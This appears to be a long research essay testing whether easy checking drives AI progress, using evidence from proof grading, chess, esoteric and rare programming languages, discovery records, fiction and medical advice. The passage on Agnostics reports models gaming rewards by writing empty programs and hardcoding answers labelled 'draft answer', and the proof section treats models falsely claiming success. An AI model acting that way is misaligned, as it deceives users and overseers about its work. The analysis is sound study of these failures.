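The gap for contest proofs seems to have narrowed a great deal between Petrov and colleagues' test and DeepSeekMath-V2, but some of the improvement comes from extra computing power and selection. DeepSeek picked its best proof out of many, whereas Petrov and colleagues averaged single attempts. The two results also come from different contests.

It is also unclear when checking improved. DeepSeek described its grader in November 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI had said that an experimental model scored 35 out of 42 at the same olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). That score is equivalent to DeepSeek's five solved problems. An OpenAI researcher said very little of the work on the model was specific to the contest, and the company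 credited general-purpose training and longer reasoning time. OpenAI may already have had a good proof grader; if it didn't, its model reached this level without one. OpenAI also says that a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics, disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

To separate better checking from better models, one would want a control series: the same measurements, on the same dates, for work that did not become easier to check. If the gap for proofs fell by 60 points and the gap for the control work fell by 40, easier checking would get credit for at most the other 20, unless it had helped the control work as well. The control would need to have several features:

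- The same models do both kinds of work, with the same number of attempts and the same time to think.
- The work draws on similar training data, investment and expert users.
- Independent experts judge new problems at every date, by an unchanged standard.
- Someone records apparent success as well as real success, for example by noting whether the model claims to have succeeded.
- There is room for improvement at the start.

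Final-answer problems fail on the last point, because models were already close to full marks on many of them in early 2025. Other fields, such as law, fail on the second. The best candidate is probably a part of mathematical work that neither Lean nor DeepSeek's grader was built to judge, such as whether a paper explains its ideas clearly or credits earlier work. Petrov and colleagues noted invented citations and muddled writing in 2025, and mathematicians complained about missing citations and unreadable papers in 2026. But these scattered observations concern different models, tasks and readers, and nobody scored them on a common scale, so they are not a control series, and neither *Proof or Bluff?* nor *DeepSeekMath-V2* provides one.

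Even with such a control, the comparison could understate the effect of checking, because learning to find faults in proofs may also make a model better at explaining and citing, which would improve the control work too. This is a serious possibility, since OpenAI said that the same reinforcement learning system produced its olympiad result, its agent for general computer tasks and its entry in a programming contest.

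A perfect control would still leave the choice between learned performativity and capability shortfall open. Suppose a model proves a share $q$ of the problems correctly and says so each time. Suppose it also claims success on a share $c$ of the problems it gets wrong. Then

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{q + (1-q)c}_{\text{claimed}} - \underbrace{q}_{\text{correct}} = (1-q)\,c.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $c = 1$, roughly the best result of early 2025, the gap is 0.7. It shrinks to 0.1 if $q$ rises to 0.9 and the model still claims success every time, which means it has become better at proving theorems but no more honest about its failures. The gap also shrinks to 0.1 if $q$ stays at 0.3 and the model falsely claims success on only one failure in seven. In that case it is no better at proving theorems, but it has become either much more honest about its failures or better at noticing its mistakes.

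Researchers would therefore learn more from $c$ than from the gap. OpenAI's evaluation could be used to measure $c$ on a large scale, because the model attempted roughly 3,600 problems that did not lead to a published result. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If it also published the model's report on each attempt, mathematicians could count how often the model reported failure and how often it presented a false proof that somebody else had to catch.

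## Chess, rare programming languages and optimisation records

Proofs became easier to check while AI companies were putting a lot of effort into mathematics, so the two influences are hard to separate. Other tasks have been easy to check for decades but have attracted much less data or effort, like field F in the invented example. If easy checking were enough to make models good at a task, they should be good at these tasks too.

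### Chess

A short program can tell whether a chess move is legal, and a free chess engine such as Stockfish can judge the move better than any human. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy recalls that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. He thinks the reason was that "a huge amount of chess data made it into the pre-training set" because somebody at OpenAI decided to add it, which he says he saw on the internet. Many people, he recalls, credited general progress instead.

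The primary source appears to be an appendix to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It confirms that GPT-4's training data included chess games, written out as lists of moves, and that OpenAI used only games between players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. It doesn't give the number of games, describe GPT-3.5's data, or attribute the improvement to the games.

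The same paper also tested models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles. All of them had seen chess games, but the larger ones did better even before any training on puzzles, so size mattered as well as data. Hobbyists also found that one version of GPT-3.5 played at a rating of around 1800, better than GPT-4. OpenAI may have given that version similar data, but if so, simply comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can't show what effect the data had.

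Comparing models from different companies is more helpful. Willison (2024) observed in November that no model from outside OpenAI had yet played chess well, and he thought the chess games added to OpenAI's training data explained this. Some of the other companies' models were about as good at coding as OpenAI's, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain their poor chess.

Models from several companies now play chess like good club players. After an exhibition in August 2025, the organisers estimated human ratings of 1686 for the winner, OpenAI's o3, and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok 4 (Chessdom, 2025). The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates newer models on the scale of Lichess, an online chess server where ratings tend to be higher than official ones. In November 2026 it listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1963, in twelfth place, and GPT-6 Astra at 1864 on a medium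 setting. Astra had played only 14 games, so its true rating could plausibly be between 1661 and 2066.

According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Astra has also constructed a non-sofic group, a mathematical object that answers half of a question on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. Few strong club chess players could do that, and moves are easier to check than proofs about groups.

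Neural networks can play far better than this. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the moves. It had 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games without explicitly searching ahead. This suggests that general models are weak at chess mostly because nobody has trained them intensively on it. But the network can only play chess, so its success doesn't show how much training a general model would need to play as well.

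AI models are also weak on harder positions. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025, no leading model solved as many as 40% of them. Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 and solved between 40% and 75%. The puzzles they tried were slightly harder than average, since AI models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set.

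### The same problems in rarer languages

Chess and coding differ in many ways besides data, so a closer comparison keeps the problem and the check the same and changes only the programming language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program counted as correct only if it produced exactly the right output in all six tests.

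The models wrote programs in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. People invented the esoteric languages as jokes or challenges rather than for practical work. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, which stand for commands such as moving along a strip of memory or changing its contents. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. All of these languages can in principle express any program that Python can.

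| Language | GitHub projects tagged with it | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models were given each language's documentation. The 11.2% came from GPT-5.4, which had up to five attempts at each problem and received error messages between attempts. It solved nine of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 and none of the 60 harder ones. Showing models three worked examples raised their scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

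Lack of data doesn't fully explain the results, because scores across the five esoteric languages don't follow the amount of data. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace, although Sharma and Chopra group it with Brainfuck as one of the two languages with more data. The design of a language must matter too. For example, a single visible character ruins a Whitespace program, and the inventors of these languages meant them to be awkward.

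Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero, because models have done well at olympiad mathematics and improved on famous algorithms. This isn't convincing, because skill at olympiad problems doesn't make Brainfuck easy to write. A better reason to doubt that the tasks are simply too hard is that one of the two researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the documentation that the models received. It would be useful to know how long that took.

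They accept that it would take an experiment to show that data is the cause. For example, one could invent small languages of equal complexity and vary how much of each a model is trained on.

### Training with an automatic checker

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, came closer to such an experiment by changing the training. They used Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, all of which people use for practical work. The largest public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes of Julia and Fortran. Their method lets one checker serve every language:

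1. Write each problem so that a program has to read some text and print an answer. A language model can convert existing problems into this form.
2. Tell the checker, in a few lines, how to run programs in the chosen language.
3. Have the model make 32 attempts at the problem.
4. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if it prints the right answer for every test input, and 0 otherwise.

They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,369 contest problems, separately for each language. They then tested it on 499 other contest problems. The table also includes an untrained model from the same family that is eight times larger. The scores are percentages of attempts that solved the problem:

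| Language | Small model before | Small model after | Larger model, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 22 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 1 |

In Lua, Julia and R, the training improved results nearly as much as making the model eight times larger. In Fortran, the small model also beat Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 6% without extended thinking. Calculating what share of the gap with Python this closed would require the small model's Python score on the same problems. Even for the best result in the table's middle column, more than three-quarters of attempts were wrong.

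The model, the problems and the check were the same before and after, so the improvement must come from the training. Some of it may come from general practice at contest problems. But that practice would be of little use to a model that couldn't write working Fortran, so the model must also have learned the language. The check had been available all along, so the model's earlier failure was at least partly due to neglect.

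Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs just for running without errors, and the models were very likely to exploit this, for example by writing empty programs. When the researchers instead based the reward only on tests the models could see, the models wrote the expected answers directly into the code and claimed to be producing a "draft answer". The language was neglected in each case, but the models faked solutions because of what the researchers chose to reward.

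### When better work has a wider gap

These results measure skill, or real success, not the demo-to-deployment gap. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts without examples or feedback failed before they could run. Such failures are so visible that they leave almost no gap between demo and deployment. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% failed this way, and many more ran but gave wrong answers, which a user might miss.

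Training can shift a model's failures from obvious errors to less visible ones. In a sample of a small model's OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35% after training, while the share with logical flaws rose from 18% to 25%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues think the shallow errors had been hiding deeper ones. Suppose a user assumes that a program without syntax errors is right. Apparent success then rises from 45% to 65%, while real success rises from 1% to 7%. The gap between them widens from about 44 points to 58, even though the model has improved.

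This calculation is crude, partly because another language model identified the errors and partly because the success rates come from the full set of problems. But it shows a problem with the invented example, which kept apparent success at 0.9 in every field. In a severely neglected field, a model's work can be so bad that it fools nobody. The gap may be widest in fields where a model has learned enough to produce plausible work but not enough to get it right.

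### A benchmark that did not speed up

Neglect might also explain differences in how quickly models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. In a later update, Epoch reported that its general index had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without such reasoning.

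The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, kept rising in a straight line. Its tasks require models to write programs that classify data, and the benchmark automatically scores the programs by accuracy. It is therefore a coding test with easily checked results, like many of the tests on which progress had sped up. But a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

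If that is right, the general speed-up came from training on particular kinds of work and carried over to WeirdML less than one might expect. But if reasoning models gain most when they can use tools and retry many times, the restrictions could explain the result without any neglect. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a moderate acceleration.

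### Security flaws, theorems and records

In August 2026 METR asked whether people were making discoveries faster now that they had AI to help. It looked for a change around January 2026 in public records of security flaws, mathematical results and optimisation, meaning improvements to a numerical score such as a program's speed. The clearest increase was in security flaws. This table converts METR's counts for part of 2026 to a yearly rate:

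| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, to date shown | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI accounts for much of the increases for cURL and OpenSSL, but few of the Firefox and Microsoft reports credit it. The number of more serious flaws generally rose less. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the second figure may eventually match the first.

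Mathematics probably sped up too, but METR considers the evidence weak. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026. The number of new combinatorics papers on one large preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven optimisation records. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change for which a language model is credited made it 0.6% faster. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has contributed five improvements, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds, but earlier improvements were about as large. Since 2010, the best proven bound on the exponent that describes how the number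 of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size has fallen by only 0.0024, and people wrote all the proofs.

This would be surprising if verifiability alone determined progress. Most of these records have a single numerical score, so they meet Wei's requirement of a continuous reward better than security flaws do. METR was also surprised, because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple model improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

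METR proposes four explanations, without choosing between them. People may be spending far more on using AI to find security flaws. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing them. AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery, because of either the nature of the problems or how much companies trained it for them. Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, which seems especially plausible for improvements to AI itself. The fields with the fastest measured progress may also be the ones with the best records.

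Neglect fits the first explanation and part of the second. But an old record can also be hard to improve, however much anyone spends on AI, because people have already found the easy gains. The figures also warrant caution because AI agents collected and analysed them, and METR expects that its audit missed some mistakes.

METR's note measures how fast people make discoveries, not how much AI disappoints them. The security start-up complained in 2025 that models kept reporting harmless code as a potential flaw, but a list of confirmed flaws omits these false reports. If AI tools send a project 40 plausible reports and 36 are right, the gap between the share that look plausible and the share that are right is 10 percentage points. If they send 400 and 36 are right, the gap is 91 points, yet both cases add 36 flaws to the public record.

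### Verifiability as a potential

Easy checking is clearly not enough to make AI skilled at a task. Someone who thinks it matters could reply that it only creates the potential for skill, which is realised when somebody trains AI on the task. Karpathy similarly tells start-up founders that if the big AI companies have ignored a checkable task, founders can build their own training environments and "pull the lever".

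The results in Fortran support this reply, since a checker that had done nothing for the small model beforehand raised its score from 0% to 15% once researchers used it in training. But the lever works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In this kind of training, the algorithm compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If all 32 fail, they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

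$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

Before training, the small model succeeded in 0.09% of its attempts at the Fortran training problems. At that rate, if the problems were equally hard, only about 3% of them would have given it anything to learn from. Over all of training it succeeded in 6.64% of its attempts, and at that rate 89% of the problems would have done so. At the start of training, a page of advice on common Fortran mistakes, written with another model's help, made success a little more likely. The researchers left the advice out of the final test.

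In Whitespace, none of the leading models solved any problem, even with eight attempts at each, so they would probably have learned very little from a checker alone. The same training also failed to improve two smaller models in Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' study, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. Models need some data or instruction first, so companion factors affect whether the check helps as well as whether anyone uses it.

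The reply also becomes impossible to refute if every failure on a checkable task is blamed on a lack of proper training on that task, because no result could then count against the importance of checking. The reply needs a prediction, such as that a given amount of training will achieve more when a checker provides the reward.

In one Fortran experiment, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 1,987 solutions and trained the small model to imitate them. The small model reached only 3%, compared with 15% when trained with the checker. This suggests the checker contributed something that extra examples did not. But Claude solved only 12% of the test problems, so many of the solutions it supplied were probably wrong. A fairer comparison would use the same number of correct examples written by Fortran experts.

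Chess and the rare languages therefore suggest that neglect matters. Like field F, however, they can't show whether effort is effective only when the results can be checked. Testing that would require a kind of work that is hard to check but has plenty of data.

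## Fiction and literary prose

Fiction is close to the opposite of chess and Fortran. Models have an enormous amount of fiction to learn from, and people often ask them to write it, but there is no agreed way to check whether a story is good.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cites a US judge's observation that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from LibGen, an online library of pirated books, and two million from a similar collection. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes an investigation that found LibGen's fiction includes about 680,000 books published after 2000.

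*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that over a third involved writing fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fanfiction and erotica. This doesn't show that a third of ChatGPT's users want fiction, because the conversations came from people who had agreed to share them in return for using a particular website, and heavy users accounted for much of the fiction. One of them had more than 30 similar conversations about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' marriage.

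It is hard to tell from these records whether the stories were any good. Gupta and colleagues think that some people ask for another version because they are dissatisfied, but that many enjoy reading one variation after another.

### Trained writers against AI models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Three writers imitated each of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, producing 150 passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the new passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, each wrote 50 passages from the same instructions.

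The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. They did this separately for 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o summarised each passage.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to write the author's passage when given the summary.
4. The copy wrote a new passage from the summary that the human writers had used. The researchers had left the author's original version of that passage out of the training.

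Step 3 involves no reward and no judgement of the model's writing. The model simply learns to make the author's words more probable.

The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though none judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited online. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, in random order and without labels, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair, giving 10,920 judgements.

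The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage with the odds of a reader choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

A ratio above 1 favours the AI. Because of the square, the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. A ratio of 0.13, for example, means that readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

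| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
| Lay readers, style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| Lay readers, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

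Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. One passage, in the style of Tony Tulathimutte, was about a man who comes out by email to everyone he knows and gets a disappointingly mild response. The prompted GPT-4o compared his choice of subject line to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version, and each complained about at least one of these images. The same human passage lost all three votes against the fine-tuned model's version, and the experts praised the AI's narrative voice.

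Fine-tuning wasn't the only difference in the before-and-after comparison. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Only one fine-tuned passage represented each of these 30 authors, so the result rests on 30 short texts. The researchers replaced passages that left out required content or copied the author, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and logical slips. The summaries supplied the events, so the experiment tested prose, not the ability to invent a plot or sustain one over a novel.

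The blinding may also have worked less well for the prompted passages. An automatic detector identified 97% of them as AI-written, compared with 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts chose a prompted passage less often when the detector rated it more likely to be AI-written. They may have recognised AI writing and marked it down for that reason, but their written explanations also point to real faults in the text, such as clichés and endings that spell out what the reader already knows.

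### What the extra training changed

Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and nobody checked the model's writing for quality during training. Yet the experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time, up from 27%. So GPT-4o's default prose can't have been weak mainly because of a fixed lack of skill, at least in short passages.

But the model may have lacked the skill until it learned it from the books. Fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the prompts, so the experiment does not rule out a shortage of data. The fine-tuned models did no better for authors who had written more, which is some evidence against a shortage. However, this analysis pooled all readers, with about seven in eight judgements coming from lay readers, and even the author who had written the least supplied a complete body of work.

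GPT-4o had probably seen many of these books in its original training. If so, fine-tuning may have mostly brought out abilities that its default style was hiding. A control in which researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated text would help distinguish the two possibilities. They could give separate copies of GPT-4o the same amount of training on different texts and have the same experts judge the results:

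| Text used for fine-tuning | What it would mean if experts liked the prose as much as after training on the target author |
|---|---|
| Another novelist's books | The model did not need more of the target author's writing |
| Human prose with no literary ambition, such as manuals | The model only needed to drop its default style |
| Stories written by AI | Practice at turning summaries into passages was enough |

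Suppose experts chose the AI passage 47% of the time when the model had been trained on manuals. Then 20 of the 31 percentage points gained would not depend on literary data. The question about quality would matter most, because a model trained on manuals would obviously be worse at imitating Atwood.

The closest existing evidence comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which found that fine-tuning on one novelist's books also revived models' memory of other authors' books. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had much less effect. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can bring out what a model has already learned, although remembering a book is different from writing well.

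The training also involved some check on quality, because editors chose to publish these books, and critics and prize juries singled out many of the authors. The researchers could therefore pick good examples by reputation without judging anything the model wrote. The Fortran model that learned by imitation had much less reliable examples to copy.

If the default style was hiding the model's ability, it's still unclear where that style came from. Training on human approval could have taught the model to write to impress raters. A company might also choose a polite, inoffensive voice because it suits emails and homework. Copyright may play a part too, since Chakrabarty and colleagues note that some developers block requests to write in the style of particular authors.

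### Expert and lay readers

When judging quality, lay readers chose the prompted passages over the work of trained writers 57% of the time, while experts did so only 27% of the time. If a developer used lay readers' choices as an approval reward, training could push a model towards prose that experts dislike.

The reasons readers gave suggest how this might happen. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed them using an earlier sample of 131 lay readers. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, the imagery and whether the emotion seemed earned. One lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences.

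Lay readers also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones. Agreement among experts was 0.41 and 0.67. Expert opinion is therefore a rough check on prose, though a slow and expensive one. At the experiment's rate, three expert opinions on one pair cost $22.50. Lay opinions are cheaper, but a developer would have to average many of them, and the average might mostly reflect how easy the text is to read.

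Lay taste may not explain the default style, however. Lay readers chose the fine-tuned passages 70% of the time and the prompted ones 57% of the time. They never compared the two directly, but it seems they too would have preferred prose closer to the authors' own. Raters may have had only the default style to choose from, and, as with the Fortran checker, approval can't reinforce what the model never produces.

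If the lay verdict is treated as apparent success and the expert verdict as real success, the gap in quality is about 30 percentage points for the prompted models and 12 for the fine-tuned one, a reduction of more than half without any automatic check. This comparison assumes that the experts are right about what fiction is for. If someone asks a chatbot for a story to enjoy on the train and enjoys it, the story has served its purpose, whatever an MFA graduate would think of it.

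First impressions can mislead experts too. In interviews after the experiment, one expert worried that they had looked mainly for readability and might have preferred the easier passage to the more original one. Both groups judged about a page of text. Someone who had read 300 pages in the same voice could better judge how well it works.

### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can use reinforcement learning on prose without an agreed way to check its quality. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes researchers using language models as judges because creative writing has no correct answer to compare with. In one of the simplest versions, from *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), the judge gives each piece of writing a reward of 1 or 0. The trained model had "excellence rates" of 92.4%, 96.6% and 95.0% on three measures, ahead of several much better-known models, including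 GPT-4o.

More recent methods have the judge score each item of a rubric. In *Writer-R1* (2026), the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is the maximum. A story that gets 8 out of 10 for voice, 6 out of 10 for plot and 3 out of 5 for dialogue earns 17/25, or 0.68. If the judge returns no valid scores, the story gets 0.4. A story that deserved 0.2 would therefore earn twice as much if it confused the judge badly enough. There is no suggestion that the model learned to do this, but it shows how easily a reward for prose can pay for something else.

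*POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories using a rubric worth up to 108 points. A leading model scores each story against the rubric, citing evidence from the text. One criterion, predictability and cliché, is close to what the experts complained about in the prompted passages, but it may cover only a small part of what they disliked. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon estimated that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the AI detector's scores and the experts' choices, and that clichés and two other measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a model could avoid every cliché and still write prose that experts would reject.

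Another approach is to base the rubric on an expert's judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model writes a rubric for a weaker model based on how an "expert evaluator" graded 1,000-word stories. The weaker grader doesn't need to give the same scores as the expert, because training depends on how much higher or lower each story scores than the model's other attempts. If the expert gives three stories 4, 6 and 8, and the weaker grader gives them 6, 8 and 10, the effect on training is the same. This method needs only a small amount of expert judgement, but it also passes on any bad taste the expert has.

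High scores from a model judge don't show that experienced writers would think the stories had improved. The AI graders overrated bad proofs even though they had a correct solution to consult, and a judge of fiction never has one. The obvious test is to have writers compare stories from before and after the training without knowing which is which. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's experiment is better evidence than a rubric score because experts read the results, although it tested fine-tuning on books rather than training with a judge.

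### Plenty of text, but little investment

Fiction has plentiful training data but its quality is hard to verify, so it can help separate the effect of verifiability from that of the amount of data. It can't separate the effect of verifiability from that of investment. AI companies don't publish what they spend on literary quality, but they probably spend far less on it than on coding, given how common training environments for coding are.

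So fiction is not like the well-supplied field in the invented example, which had $V = 0.2$ and $D = 0.9$. Experts may dislike default AI prose because good prose is hard to reward, or because companies have not tried hard to improve it. The low cost of fine-tuning makes neglect more plausible. If $81 and one author's books can produce short passages that experts prefer to those of trained writers, a company with billions of dollars could presumably have improved its default prose, though it would have had to deal with the authors' copyright.

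A better test would be for a company to spend heavily on literary quality for several years. If experts still disliked the prose, the difficulty of checking it would be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

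## Medical advice with lay users and with clinicians

Lay readers and trained writers disagreed about the same passages of fiction, but neither group had to act on what they read. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has to decide whether to call an ambulance. In medicine, researchers can also compare lay users with clinicians while keeping the model roughly the same. If AI disappoints one group more than the other, the share of expert users in a field can affect how disappointing AI looks there, regardless of how developers trained the model.

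### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. They released the work in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions a patient should consider.

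The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. They got credit for naming conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

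The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Chose the right course of action when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |
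| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% | 68.6% |

People using these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of at most 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

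Although GPT-4o had not helped its users, they seem to have been pleased with it. They were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the exchange broke down

The models often lacked information that the participants had. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 users at first gave only some of the necessary details, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

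A missing detail could change the advice. Two people playing a patient with bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started, so the user who left out the detail was not solely to blame.

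People also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

### How much of a gap the user can create

For naming a relevant condition, the losses multiply:

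$$0.949 \times 0.723 \times 0.503 \approx 0.345.$$

The first number is the models' success rate when they work alone. The second is the fraction of that rate that remains when a participant describes the symptoms (68.6 ÷ 94.9), and the third is the most that can remain once the participant decides what to list. A buyer who saw only the models' solo results would overestimate the users' success by at least 60 percentage points, even though the models had the same medical knowledge throughout.

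For the course of action, the loss is at least 12 points on average. It is at least 20 points for GPT-4o but could be as little as 5 for Llama 3, where the difference was not statistically significant.

The 12-point figure is more trustworthy because everyone chose exactly one course of action. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one, and wrong answers aren't penalized. If each condition had an independent 38.7% chance of being correct, someone who named five would include a correct one 91% of the time. A model working alone may well name more conditions than a person, so longer lists could account for some of the 60 points.

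Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as patients without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. More than half of the 60-point loss in naming conditions therefore occurred without human users, while the loss in choosing a course of action disappeared. But GPT-4o's medical knowledge probably still influenced its answers, and its results for each scenario did not predict people's results well.

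The experiment had no group of clinicians, so it can't show that expertise would have closed the gap. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Some of the loss may occur whenever a person combines a model's advice with their own judgement.

### Newer models and other trials with the public

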